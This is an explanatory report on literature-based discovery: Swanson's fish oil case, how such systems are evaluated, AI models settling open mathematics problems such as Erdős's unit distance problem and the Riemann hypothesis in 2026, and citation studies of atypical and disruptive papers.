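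A later rerun shows how quickly the candidates multiply. Pierret and colleagues describe how the researcher Marc Weeber used only articles from before November 1985:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Find articles on Raynaud's | 1,246 articles |
| Extract related concepts in anatomy and physiology | 57 concepts |
| Choose the ones about blood and find articles on them | 10,611 articles |
| Extract the concepts that occur with them | 7,702 concepts |
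| Remove those already mentioned with Raynaud's | 6,747 concepts |
| Keep only dietary factors | 206 concepts |

Fish oil stood out among the 206 remaining candidates, where it appeared under several names. But the last step, which removed 97% of the candidates, depended on guessing that the answer lay in diet. Without that guess, a researcher would have faced thousands of substances, genes and processes. Even if half of the 206 were synonyms or obvious nonsense, testing each of the others in a trial as small as the one in Albany would take about 3,300 patients for this disease alone.

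This happens because the chains branch. If every concept has 50 known links, two steps lead to as many as 2,500 concepts and three steps to 125,000. In a letter about Swanson's work, the citation analysts Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that the real path from fish oil to Raynaud's might run through two successive changes in the blood. They accepted that allowing such paths would produce more hypotheses, and thought the diversity might be good. It would be if the hypotheses were easy to test. Otherwise, it worsens the shortage of testing capacity that Weitzman's model predicts.

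*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) examined 176 papers and found that most attempts to shorten the lists rank candidates by similarity. The review warns that this favours incremental discoveries. A link between distant fields, which is what Swanson wanted, is likely to rank low.

### How researchers evaluate the systems

Systems that suggest undiscovered links are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what those links are. Experts can judge the suggestions, but this takes a lot of their time. According to *Predicting implicit concept embeddings for singular relationship discovery replication* (2025), the most common method is to repeat a known discovery. Researchers give the system only the literature from before the discovery and see how high it ranks the right answer.

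Moreau objects that for three decades researchers have mostly tested their systems on the same few discoveries, especially Swanson's first two. Developers who know the answer can adjust their filters, consciously or not, until fish oil ranks near the top. *Avoiding background knowledge* adds that a system can seem excellent just by suggesting many connections, most of which are not worth pursuing.

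*Time-slicing* uses many more cases. Researchers choose a cut-off year, run the system on earlier papers, and check which of its suggested pairs of concepts appear together in later ones. Suppose a system suggests 1,000 pairs, and 100 of them are among the 2,000 new pairs in the later papers. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that appeared, is 10%, and its recall, the share of new pairs that it predicted, is 5%.

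A new pair is seldom a discovery. Moreau's examples include Ebola virus with professional burnout and Alzheimer's disease with the elderly, pairs that both occur in Medline. Time-slicing also counts a valuable link as a mistake if researchers continue to neglect it, so it rewards systems for predicting what researchers were going to study anyway.

Moreau concludes that the field is "built on sand" and remains mostly theoretical, with little uptake among biomedical researchers. Moreau also cites a 2007 letter showing that three discoveries claimed in an earlier paper were not discoveries, although that paper had presumably passed peer review. *Dyport*, a 2024 benchmark, tries to improve evaluation by taking the importance of new connections into account, but it too describes evaluation as a major unsolved problem.

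The number of reported discoveries is a poor guide to how well the method works. Lardos and colleagues collected 57 publications with 91 uses of the method, each covering one or more discoveries. But they count any predicted relationship as a discovery, even if nobody has confirmed it, and in many of the 91 uses researchers were rediscovering known relationships to check their software.

### Language models join the search

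Researchers were still building on Swanson's scheme in June 2026, as in *Finding New Connections between Concepts from Medline Database Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2026). The main change is the use of language models. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of these models in research, traces their use for generating hypotheses partly to literature-based discovery. *BioVerge* (2025) presents a benchmark for AI agents that generate biomedical hypotheses and evaluate their own work.

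Language models may be most useful for sorting the candidate links. Older programs can run thousands of searches and find terms that occur together unusually often, but they can't assess whether the articles support the proposed link. *SKiM-GPT*, a system from 2025, adds a language model to do this. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses*, from June 2026, uses language models to weigh the published evidence for rival hypotheses. Its stated reason, shared by critics of the older systems, is that programs generate more hypotheses than anyone can reasonably evaluate, and many of them are false.

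Such a reader could probably cut Weeber's 206 concepts to a short list. Fish oil would belong on it, because dozens of articles supported several plausible mechanisms by which it could help. But as with the copper oxides, reading could only identify what was worth testing, and the results in patients were still inconclusive decades later.

### Many, valuable or quick?

Swanson's work shows that published findings can imply a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has stated in print, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many useful hypotheses could be found this way. To estimate that number, researchers would have to test a random sample of the suggested links and count the successes. Seven cases in ten years could mean that good links are rare, or that very few people were looking.

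The known benefits are modest. Fish oil delayed Raynaud's attacks by about 15 minutes in one small trial, and magnesium may cheaply help some people with migraine. Neither case has a long record of measurements from which to calculate a discontinuity, and neither looks like the leap to 93 K in superconductors.

Results also came slowly. The first from a trial appeared two years after Swanson's proposal, which is fast for medicine, but his proposal may not be the reason. Other laboratories confirmed the discovery of copper oxide superconductors within a year because they could make a sample and measure it themselves. Testing a claim about patients requires volunteers, months of treatment and usually several trials. Literature-based discovery should produce results much sooner in subjects where checking an idea takes minutes.

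## Open mathematics problems solved by AI in 2026

Mathematics comes close to meeting that condition because someone can check whether two published ideas fit together in a proof without running an experiment. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its AI models had used algebraic number theory to settle a famous question about points in the plane. Nine mathematicians who studied the answer then wrote about why people had missed it.

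### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since almost every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that the same grid has more pairs of points at some longer distances. Among points with whole-number coordinates, a distance of 5 occurs in 12 directions, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Almost every point in a large grid therefore has 12 others at distance 5, so n points form about 6n such pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts these pairs at distance 1. A distance of √325 occurs in 24 directions, which gives about 12n pairs. The number of directions has no limit, but each increase needs a larger grid. Erdős's best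 choice of distance gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than his grid. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3). For decades, neither this upper bound nor the lower bound from Erdős's grid improved much.

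OpenAI (2026) tested a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced a counterexample for this one. The counterexample is a family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

### From the grid to larger number systems

The nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version starts by treating each point (a, b) in Erdős's grid as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, multiply and factor much as whole numbers do.

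Some primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each prime gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both points lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. But Erdős's gain fades because the primes get larger, so each doubling needs a bigger expansion of the grid than the one before.

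The new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. For example, adding √5 to the Gaussian integers gives every number two versions, one with √5 and one with −√5 in its place. The prime 101 splits into one pair of factors, (10 + i)(10 − i), in the Gaussian integers, but into two pairs in the larger system. Adding more numbers of the right kind gives systems where every number has f versions and 101 splits into f pairs. One prime then provides as many choices as f different primes did in the grid.

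The drawback of larger systems is that their numbers crowd together in the plane. With √5 available, √5 − 2 is about 0.24, its square is about 0.06, and higher powers get arbitrarily close to zero. But the other version of this number, −√5 − 2, is about −4.24, and its powers grow in size. The proof therefore keeps only numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. Only finitely many numbers remain, and plotting one version of each gives the points. In the systems used here, a number at distance 1 from zero in one version is at distance 1 in all of them, so adding such a number to a point well inside the permitted region always gives another permitted point at distance 1 from the first.

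The choices determine how many unit steps there are. If each of the f pairs offers k + 1 options, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Some don't correspond to actual numbers, because unique factorisation can fail in large systems. The combinations fall into h kinds, where h is the class number, so at least (k + 1)^f / h of them are of the same kind. Comparing those with one another yields at least that many numbers at distance exactly 1 from zero.

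The construction gives at most A^f points and at least ½(AB)^f pairs at unit distance, where A and B are constants. If B is greater than 1, its n points have at least ½n^(1 + log B/log A) such pairs. For example, if A were a million and B were 2, the exponent would be 1.05 no matter how large f is.

This works only if there are infinitely many ever larger number systems in which h never outgrows the number of choices and the numbers never become too sparse. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 provides them. It concerns groups, which are collections of symmetries. A few symmetries, called generators, produce all the others, and relations are rules by which certain sequences of generators cancel out. A group of the relevant type with d generators must be infinite if it has no more than d²/4 relations. An infinite group gives an infinite tower of number systems, each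 containing the one before.

In their example, Alon and colleagues build a tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and require 101 to split completely at every level. The group has five generators and at most six relations. It is infinite because six is just under 5²/4 = 6.25. Because the list of primes is fixed, h also stays below a constant raised to the power f, so B is greater than 1 when k is large enough.

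The exponent in this example is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step of the argument and raised the exponent to 1.014114. This is still far from the upper bound of 4/3, and n^0.014 grows tenfold only when n grows by a factor of about 10⁷¹. But any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

### Why people missed it

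The people who knew the problem were mostly not the people who knew the tools used to solve it. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but two of the number theorists who wrote about the solution, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never come across it.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four conditions for disproving the conjecture. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on it, try seriously to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of number systems to see that existing theorems would suffice. If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

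An early calculation might have put off even someone who met the first three. Will Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take ever larger regions of it. The number of unit pairs then depends on how many small primes the system has. But for large X, every system has about X/log X primes of size up to X, so the calculation gives Erdős's old bound for any system. This makes trying another system seem pointless, let alone an infinite sequence of them. The model instead fixed the size of the region and let the system grow.

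Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number systems, but kept their degree (roughly, the number of versions of each number) bounded. Tsimerman had also considered letting the degree increase, but this seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. A literature search would not have found this attempt.

Daniel Litt offers two explanations for problems like this one. Researchers may have fixed on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from areas that most of them don't know. If so, Litt writes, the incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science". Wood believes that experts like those who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together and they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to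 assemble such a group.

Wood's claim is plausible but untestable now that everyone knows the answer. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious, and that this construction is intimidating even for someone who knows roughly how it goes. Most of the many ways to set it up don't work.

The tools had long been available, and mathematicians had already applied some of them to other problems. Hendrik Lenstra used infinite towers of number systems to construct error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had counted combinations of factors in a similar way for another purpose. If the theorem of 1964 was the last essential part, the combination was possible for about 62 years before anyone used it, compared with five to 13 years for the copper oxides. Number theory was also closer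 to the problem than it first seems, since Erdős's own construction relied on it.

The jump cannot be measured in years of earlier progress, because the best long-run exponent had stayed at 1 since 1946. Sawin had an exponent of 1.014 by the day OpenAI announced the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. However, Sawin finds serious obstacles to using the method for unit distances in three dimensions, or for finding the smallest number of different distances among n points in the plane.

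### Measuring difficulty by hints

Tim Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. To make this comparison more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it.

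The idea adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Suppose the hints are k bits long and the expert then needs time t to finish the proof. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible sequences, so Gowers proposes a difficulty of roughly 2^k + t. Ten bits allow 1,024 sequences, which a patient person could try, but 30 bits allow more than a billion.

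For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between a proof and a counterexample takes one bit, but Gowers thinks this hint should count for more because it would have so surprised experts. If they put the chance of a counterexample at, say, 1 in 32, the hint would be worth five bits by the usual formula. A second, fairly standard hint would be to move from Erdős's grid to other number systems. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might need more hints, but Gowers suspects the total is fairly short, because much of the rest was in the literature and "look it up" is a short hint.

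Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of different distances, a closely related result by humans, would need a much longer set of hints. He stresses that these are guesses, and nobody has yet measured a proof this way. Still, the measure helps explain why combining distant fields can be hard for people and easier for a machine. Such a combination may need only a short hint that specialists find very surprising, and a model trained on the literature of both fields may not need that hint.

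In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### How many problems were like this

Litt can name only a few earlier cases in which a short, clever argument settled a well-known problem, such as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, but suspects that more will appear soon.

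Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that ChatGPT solved another Erdős problem with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to use on this type of question. The mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. ChatGPT's write-up was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant.

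Lists of open problems give a better idea of how often AI solves them than famous successes do. AI solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems on one list, or about 2.5%. The problems vary greatly in difficulty. In April, Bloom published a list of the ten best, partly because AI had already solved much easier ones, which led some people to think that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

A much larger test followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with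 a single prompt. That is a success rate of about 9%, but the 377 results include partial progress, so the share fully solved must be lower. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

The two rates don't show a trend, because both the lists and the models differed. They also don't show how many of the solutions combined distant fields. But the absolute number of solutions is striking next to the seven cases that Swanson and Smalheiser described in their first ten years. The rates may not hold in other subjects, such as machine learning.

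An AI result on sofic groups, which are groups that permutations of finite sets can approximate, drew on work that had been neglected for less time than the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. It built on papers from 2016 and 2019. If those papers supplied the last ideas the result needed, someone could have combined them about seven years earlier.

### Attention, patience and ability

A model can also solve an old problem without combining ideas from distant fields. Perhaps nobody had studied the problem carefully, or people had given up too soon, or the model is better at mathematics than those who tried.

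The amount of attention a problem receives clearly matters. Litt observes that a human mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through entire lists. A person would hardly spend a month on each of 4,000 problems to solve a few hundred. But the amount of attention alone cannot explain the unit distance result, because that problem had received plenty from geometers and lacked it only from number theorists.

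The effect of patience is harder to separate from that of combining ideas, because the two often work together. Bloom describes the unit distance model as "combining superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". Shankar found that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, and tried ideas from many areas before it reached the right one. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore difficult constructions for longer without being overwhelmed.

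A result from August 2026 concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of its zeros apart from some well-understood ones lie on a single vertical line. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, according to Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Scientific American reports that Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2% after trying 650 ideas that failed and passing the vetting to 60 copies of itself.

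Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of the zeros lie on the line, and mathematicians added about 8 percentage points over the next 52 years. Claude's 25.6 points equal about 160 years of progress at that rate. This would count as a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but nothing in either account suggests that the main cause was an idea from a distant field.

AI's ability shows most clearly in problems where experts already knew which approach to try. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof broadly follows one of the expected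 routes. The difficulty lay in carrying out the plan, which was to construct an approximate solution numerically and then show rigorously that an exact one lies nearby.

Wood also warns about drawing conclusions from these successes, because published results leave out the many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Many failures would not make the successful proofs less useful, but they would mean that some of what looks like insight comes from making many attempts.

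### The Riemann hypothesis

The results of October and November were much harder than the unit distance problem. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps all the zeros at least some fixed distance from one edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The techniques came mainly from number theory, so the combination was new, but the ideas were not obviously from distant fields.

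On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that by the next day the Lean community had certified that the code proves the right statement. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

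An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three stages. The first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. In the second, a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above that limit, so no such zero exists. In the third, the symmetry of the zeros about the line rules out zeros to the left as well. Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses long chains of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and tools from several other parts of number theory.

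First impressions of the proof's sources support this. Tao's "very initial analysis" was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge guided Claude to this combination through months of repeated work. They started from two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and one of those ideas was new.

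In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by using Claude to assign the steps of five Lean proofs to 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs, which included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Zador is not a mathematician, and the sorting was automatic and based largely on file names. The proof could also span more fields simply because it is 17 million lines long.

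Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, have already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of its earlier length, in five days. The shorter version passed all six independent checks that Rubinstein's team ran. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers lists the published results that the Lean code uses, but still takes 13 numbered statements as given. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but leaves out the hardest arithmetic bound, which is the part people understand least and therefore the part most likely to contain new ideas.

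### Credit

Advances made from published ideas raise the question of who should get credit. Wood complains that the model's paper on unit distances did not properly cite earlier work containing closely related ideas. When human authors omit such work, their colleagues assume that they did not know it, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of it. The model probably used papers on towers of number systems by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Victor Wang asks whether the three had imagined their work leading to headlines and perhaps large profits for an AI company.

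The Riemann proof started a different dispute. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage (2026), also a number theorist, disagrees in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that proving a theorem and understanding it used to go together but are now separate achievements. Borrowing a comparison from Litt, Persiflage likens Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof in a library of every possible book and took it off the shelf. In a footnote, Persiflage concedes that this gives Alpöge too little credit and admits to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

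### Known techniques or new theory

Many mathematicians expected the hardest problems to need new theory. Litt wrote in May that well-known open problems in algebraic and arithmetic geometry are seldom solved by a clever argument using existing tools. Zador recalls Tao saying in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, Tao still thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI and guessed that further progress might come around 2050.

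So far the proof looks more like Tao's second possibility, a new connection, but "joining known techniques" describes the unit distance proof better. Readers with a year or so of graduate number theory can follow the unit distance proof in a few pages, while this one takes 76,000 lines of code even after shortening. By Gowers's measure, an expert would probably need a far longer set of hints to reconstruct it, many of them about how to make the known tools work together. Nearly every long proof uses earlier theorems, so counting those theorems doesn't show how much of the difficulty lay in combining them.

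A later announcement is clearer evidence of new theory. In early December, Alpöge announced results on many major problems in number theory. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, quotes Alpöge as saying that the key was finding "the right definition, at which point everything was ready". If earlier mathematicians had only suspected that such a definition must exist, no search of published papers could have found it. Woit could not find the definition in any readable form, so other mathematicians cannot yet tell how much of it comes from existing work.

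## What millions of papers and patents show

The copper oxides, fish oil and the unit distance problem became well known because someone found something worth reporting, so these cases can't show whether combining distant fields usually works. Researchers have tried to find out from the reference lists of millions of papers, assuming that the sources a paper cites together reveal which ideas it combines.

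### Measuring how unusual a combination is

*Atypicality* is how unusual a paper's pairs of cited sources are, compared with chance. The most widely used measure comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), which studied 17.9 million papers from all fields. It took every pair of references in each paper, noted which two journals they came from, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred in a year.

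Some journals appear together often simply because everyone cites them. To allow for this, Uzzi and colleagues had a computer shuffle the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received the same, and then counted the pairs again. Each pair of journals gets a score,

z = (observed − expected) / σ,

where "expected" is the average count after shuffling and σ is the standard deviation of that count. If two journals occur together 40 times, but 100 times on average after shuffling, and σ is 12, their score is −5 and the pair is atypical. If they occur together 400 times, the score is +25 and the pair is conventional. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

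A paper that cites one article from each of five journals contains ten journal pairs. Suppose their scores are −8, −3, 20, 45, 110, 130, 150, 180, 220 and 300. The median is 120, so the paper relies mainly on familiar combinations. The 10th percentile, the cutoff for the most unusual tenth of the pairs, is below zero, so the paper also contains an atypical combination.

By this measure, most science is very conventional. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% had a 10th percentile below zero.

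Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. They then divided papers by whether their median was in the upper or lower half and whether their 10th percentile was below zero:

| Hits per 100 papers | Some atypical pairs | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

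The most successful papers stayed close to familiar literature but added a few unusual sources. Citations were highest for papers that were more conventional overall than 85 to 95% of the rest. Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018) report in *International Research Collaboration* that Boyack and Klavans reproduced the main results with a different database and formula, but also found differences between disciplines.

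The score measures how rare a combination is, which is only a rough guide to how far apart the ideas are. An atypical pair may come from related fields, and many pairs that cross disciplines are not atypical. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of cross-disciplinary journal pairs scored below zero, because many disciplines, such as chemistry and biology, have long cited each other.

### Outsiders with a new approach

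*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) looks at both what papers are about and which journals they cite. It covers almost 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Its model predicts the next year's combinations by assuming that researchers combine things that are already popular and close together. The model ranked a set of keywords from a real publication above a random set at least 95% of the time. A paper counts as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

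Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising mixes of keywords and cited journals were among the 10% most cited of their year, about five times the rate expected by chance. Papers with only a surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely to be that highly cited, and those with only a surprising mix of keywords were twice as likely. For example, Altschul and colleagues' paper on a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases had an ordinary mix of keywords, but its cited journals were more surprising than those of 97% of papers. It became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

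Shi and Evans also asked who writes such papers. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied backgrounds did somewhat better than others. The best predictor was the distance between the journals where the authors usually published and the one where the paper appeared. Papers with the most surprising distances were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Shi and Evans call such work a "knowledge expedition", in which researchers bring an unexpected approach to a problem already known in another field. A number theorist taking up the unit distance problem would have been an example.

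Expeditions made no significant difference for patents. Inventors cite distant technologies at least as readily as near ones, so an invention from outside a field is not unusual. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine are another exception. They combined surprising keywords, but the mix of journals they cited was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines give the prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. It could also mean that many of the deepest advances come from inside a field.

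### Worse on average, but more variable

*Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) used citations between patents to measure how useful inventions were. Inventions made with unfamiliar components and combinations were less useful on average, but the usefulness of new combinations also varied more, which allows for both more failures and more breakthroughs.

Unfamiliar combinations can be worse on average yet produce more exceptional results, because their value varies more. Suppose the values of both kinds follow bell curves, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar combinations, and an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar combination then has only a 37% chance of a value above 0, compared with 50% for a familiar one. The chance of exceeding 1 is about 16% for both. But about one unfamiliar combination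 in 100 exceeds 3, compared with one familiar combination in 740.

Someone who needs a single project to work is therefore better off with a familiar combination, while someone who can try hundreds and keep the best is better off with unfamiliar ones. Trying many unfamiliar combinations suits mathematics better than medicine, because a failed proof uses few resources, while each failure in medicine may be a clinical trial.

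Papers seem to follow the same pattern. Wagner and colleagues cite work by Stephan, Veugelers and Wang in which more novel articles were more likely to be either big hits or ignored. Li and colleagues object that outcomes with a higher average usually vary more anyway, so greater variation is weak evidence about new ideas. That objection may be fair for some of these studies, but it can't explain Fleming's result, because the average there was lower.

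### Citations and disruption

A paper can collect thousands of citations without replacing anything. The *disruption index* measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. It is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1.

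Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. D is then (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the same three counts for a second paper are 400, 600 and 1,000, its D is −0.1, even though it has 1,000 citations and the first paper has 80. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005.

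Li and colleagues calculated atypicality and disruption for 41 million papers and found that more atypical papers tended to disrupt less. They used the 10th percentile for atypicality, as Uzzi and colleagues had for unusual pairs. The result held across disciplines, periods and team sizes. It also held when they replaced journal pairs with the greatest distance, measured with language models, between any two fields in a paper's references.

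They also compared the preprints and published versions of 3,382 papers. When a paper became more atypical between versions, its disruption score tended to fall. This comparison is less convincing because papers often gain references during revision. One of their examples went from 18 references to 33. Later papers are more likely to cite at least one reference from a longer list, which lowers the disruption score even if the ideas are the same.

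Li and colleagues explain the main result by arguing that atypical papers usually extend a dominant idea to distant subjects, while disruptive papers replace one within the same subject. GPS, for instance, applies Einstein's theory of relativity to radio navigation without replacing either. By contrast, the paper in which Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science cited only seven works, all from mathematics and logic. Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The double-edged sword of recombination*, similarly found that nanotechnology patents that started new topics were more likely to come from a search within a narrow area, whereas broader combinations brought economic value.

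Atypical papers can be cited more than others and still disrupt less. If researchers take a well-known method into a new field, they gain readers there, but those readers may also cite the method's original source. The paper then gets many citations but a low disruption score (D). Neither citations nor D measures how much better the method worked, so neither can identify the large jumps in performance that perhaps one technology in ten ever has.

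*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) seems to contradict Li and colleagues directly. It found that highly novel papers were more likely to disrupt science than conventional ones, by 61% to 36%. Two of its authors also worked on the 2025 study, which notes that the earlier one used the median score rather than the 10th percentile. A paper with unusual references throughout may be opening a new subject, while one with a few unusual pairs may be extending an old one.

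That would reconcile the two studies, but papers that are unusual throughout are rare. Only 2.3% had a median below zero, and the share fell from 3.9% in 1970 to 1.4% in 2000. Across all papers, the correlation between novelty and disruption was only 0.05.

A single paper can both combine and replace ideas. Watson and Crick's double helix displaced a rival model with three strands, so Li and colleagues use it as an example of replacement. Lin and colleagues note that Watson and Crick's paper also cited a geophysics journal and a chemical physics journal, a pair with a score of −26.7.

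Bringing specialists together may not be enough to produce such work. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues call scientists specialists if at least half of their papers are in one of 292 fields, and generalists otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. As the number of fields in a team rose from three to ten, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% for all-specialist teams, but did not fall for all-generalist teams. This is a reason to doubt that a panel of experts, like the one Wood imagined for the unit distance problem, can fully replace one person who knows several fields.

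### Papers recognised late

Unusual papers also tend to gain influence slowly. Lin and colleagues found that disruption scores typically took about ten years to reach 80% of their final value. The DNA paper's score rose from 0.2 in its first year to nearly 0.8 ten years later. Citations to the most atypical papers could still surge after a decade, when citations to conventional papers had usually levelled off. Overall, though, atypicality was only weakly correlated with delayed recognition.

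Estimates of how many papers go unnoticed for years and then become popular differ by a factor of ten. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Glänzel and Garfield in which about 0.01% of papers had a burst of attention after ten years. That study covered only papers published before 1980, so it may have missed many that became popular later. In 2015 Ke and colleagues devised an index of delayed recognition and found a clear delay among the top 0.1% of papers. The index is continuous, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff.

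Lin and colleagues, citing Ke's study, describe how a finding that meets resistance in its own field may gain recognition from other fields as knowledge spreads. A knowledge overhang would end this way, with a result going unused until someone in another field finds a use for it. But these counts include only papers that researchers eventually noticed, and citation records can't distinguish a useful paper that nobody has rediscovered from one that isn't useful.

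### Where machine learning gets its ideas

Machine learning looks like a promising field for unusual combinations. Lin and colleagues found a stronger link between novelty and disruption in computer science and engineering than in biology, chemistry and physics.

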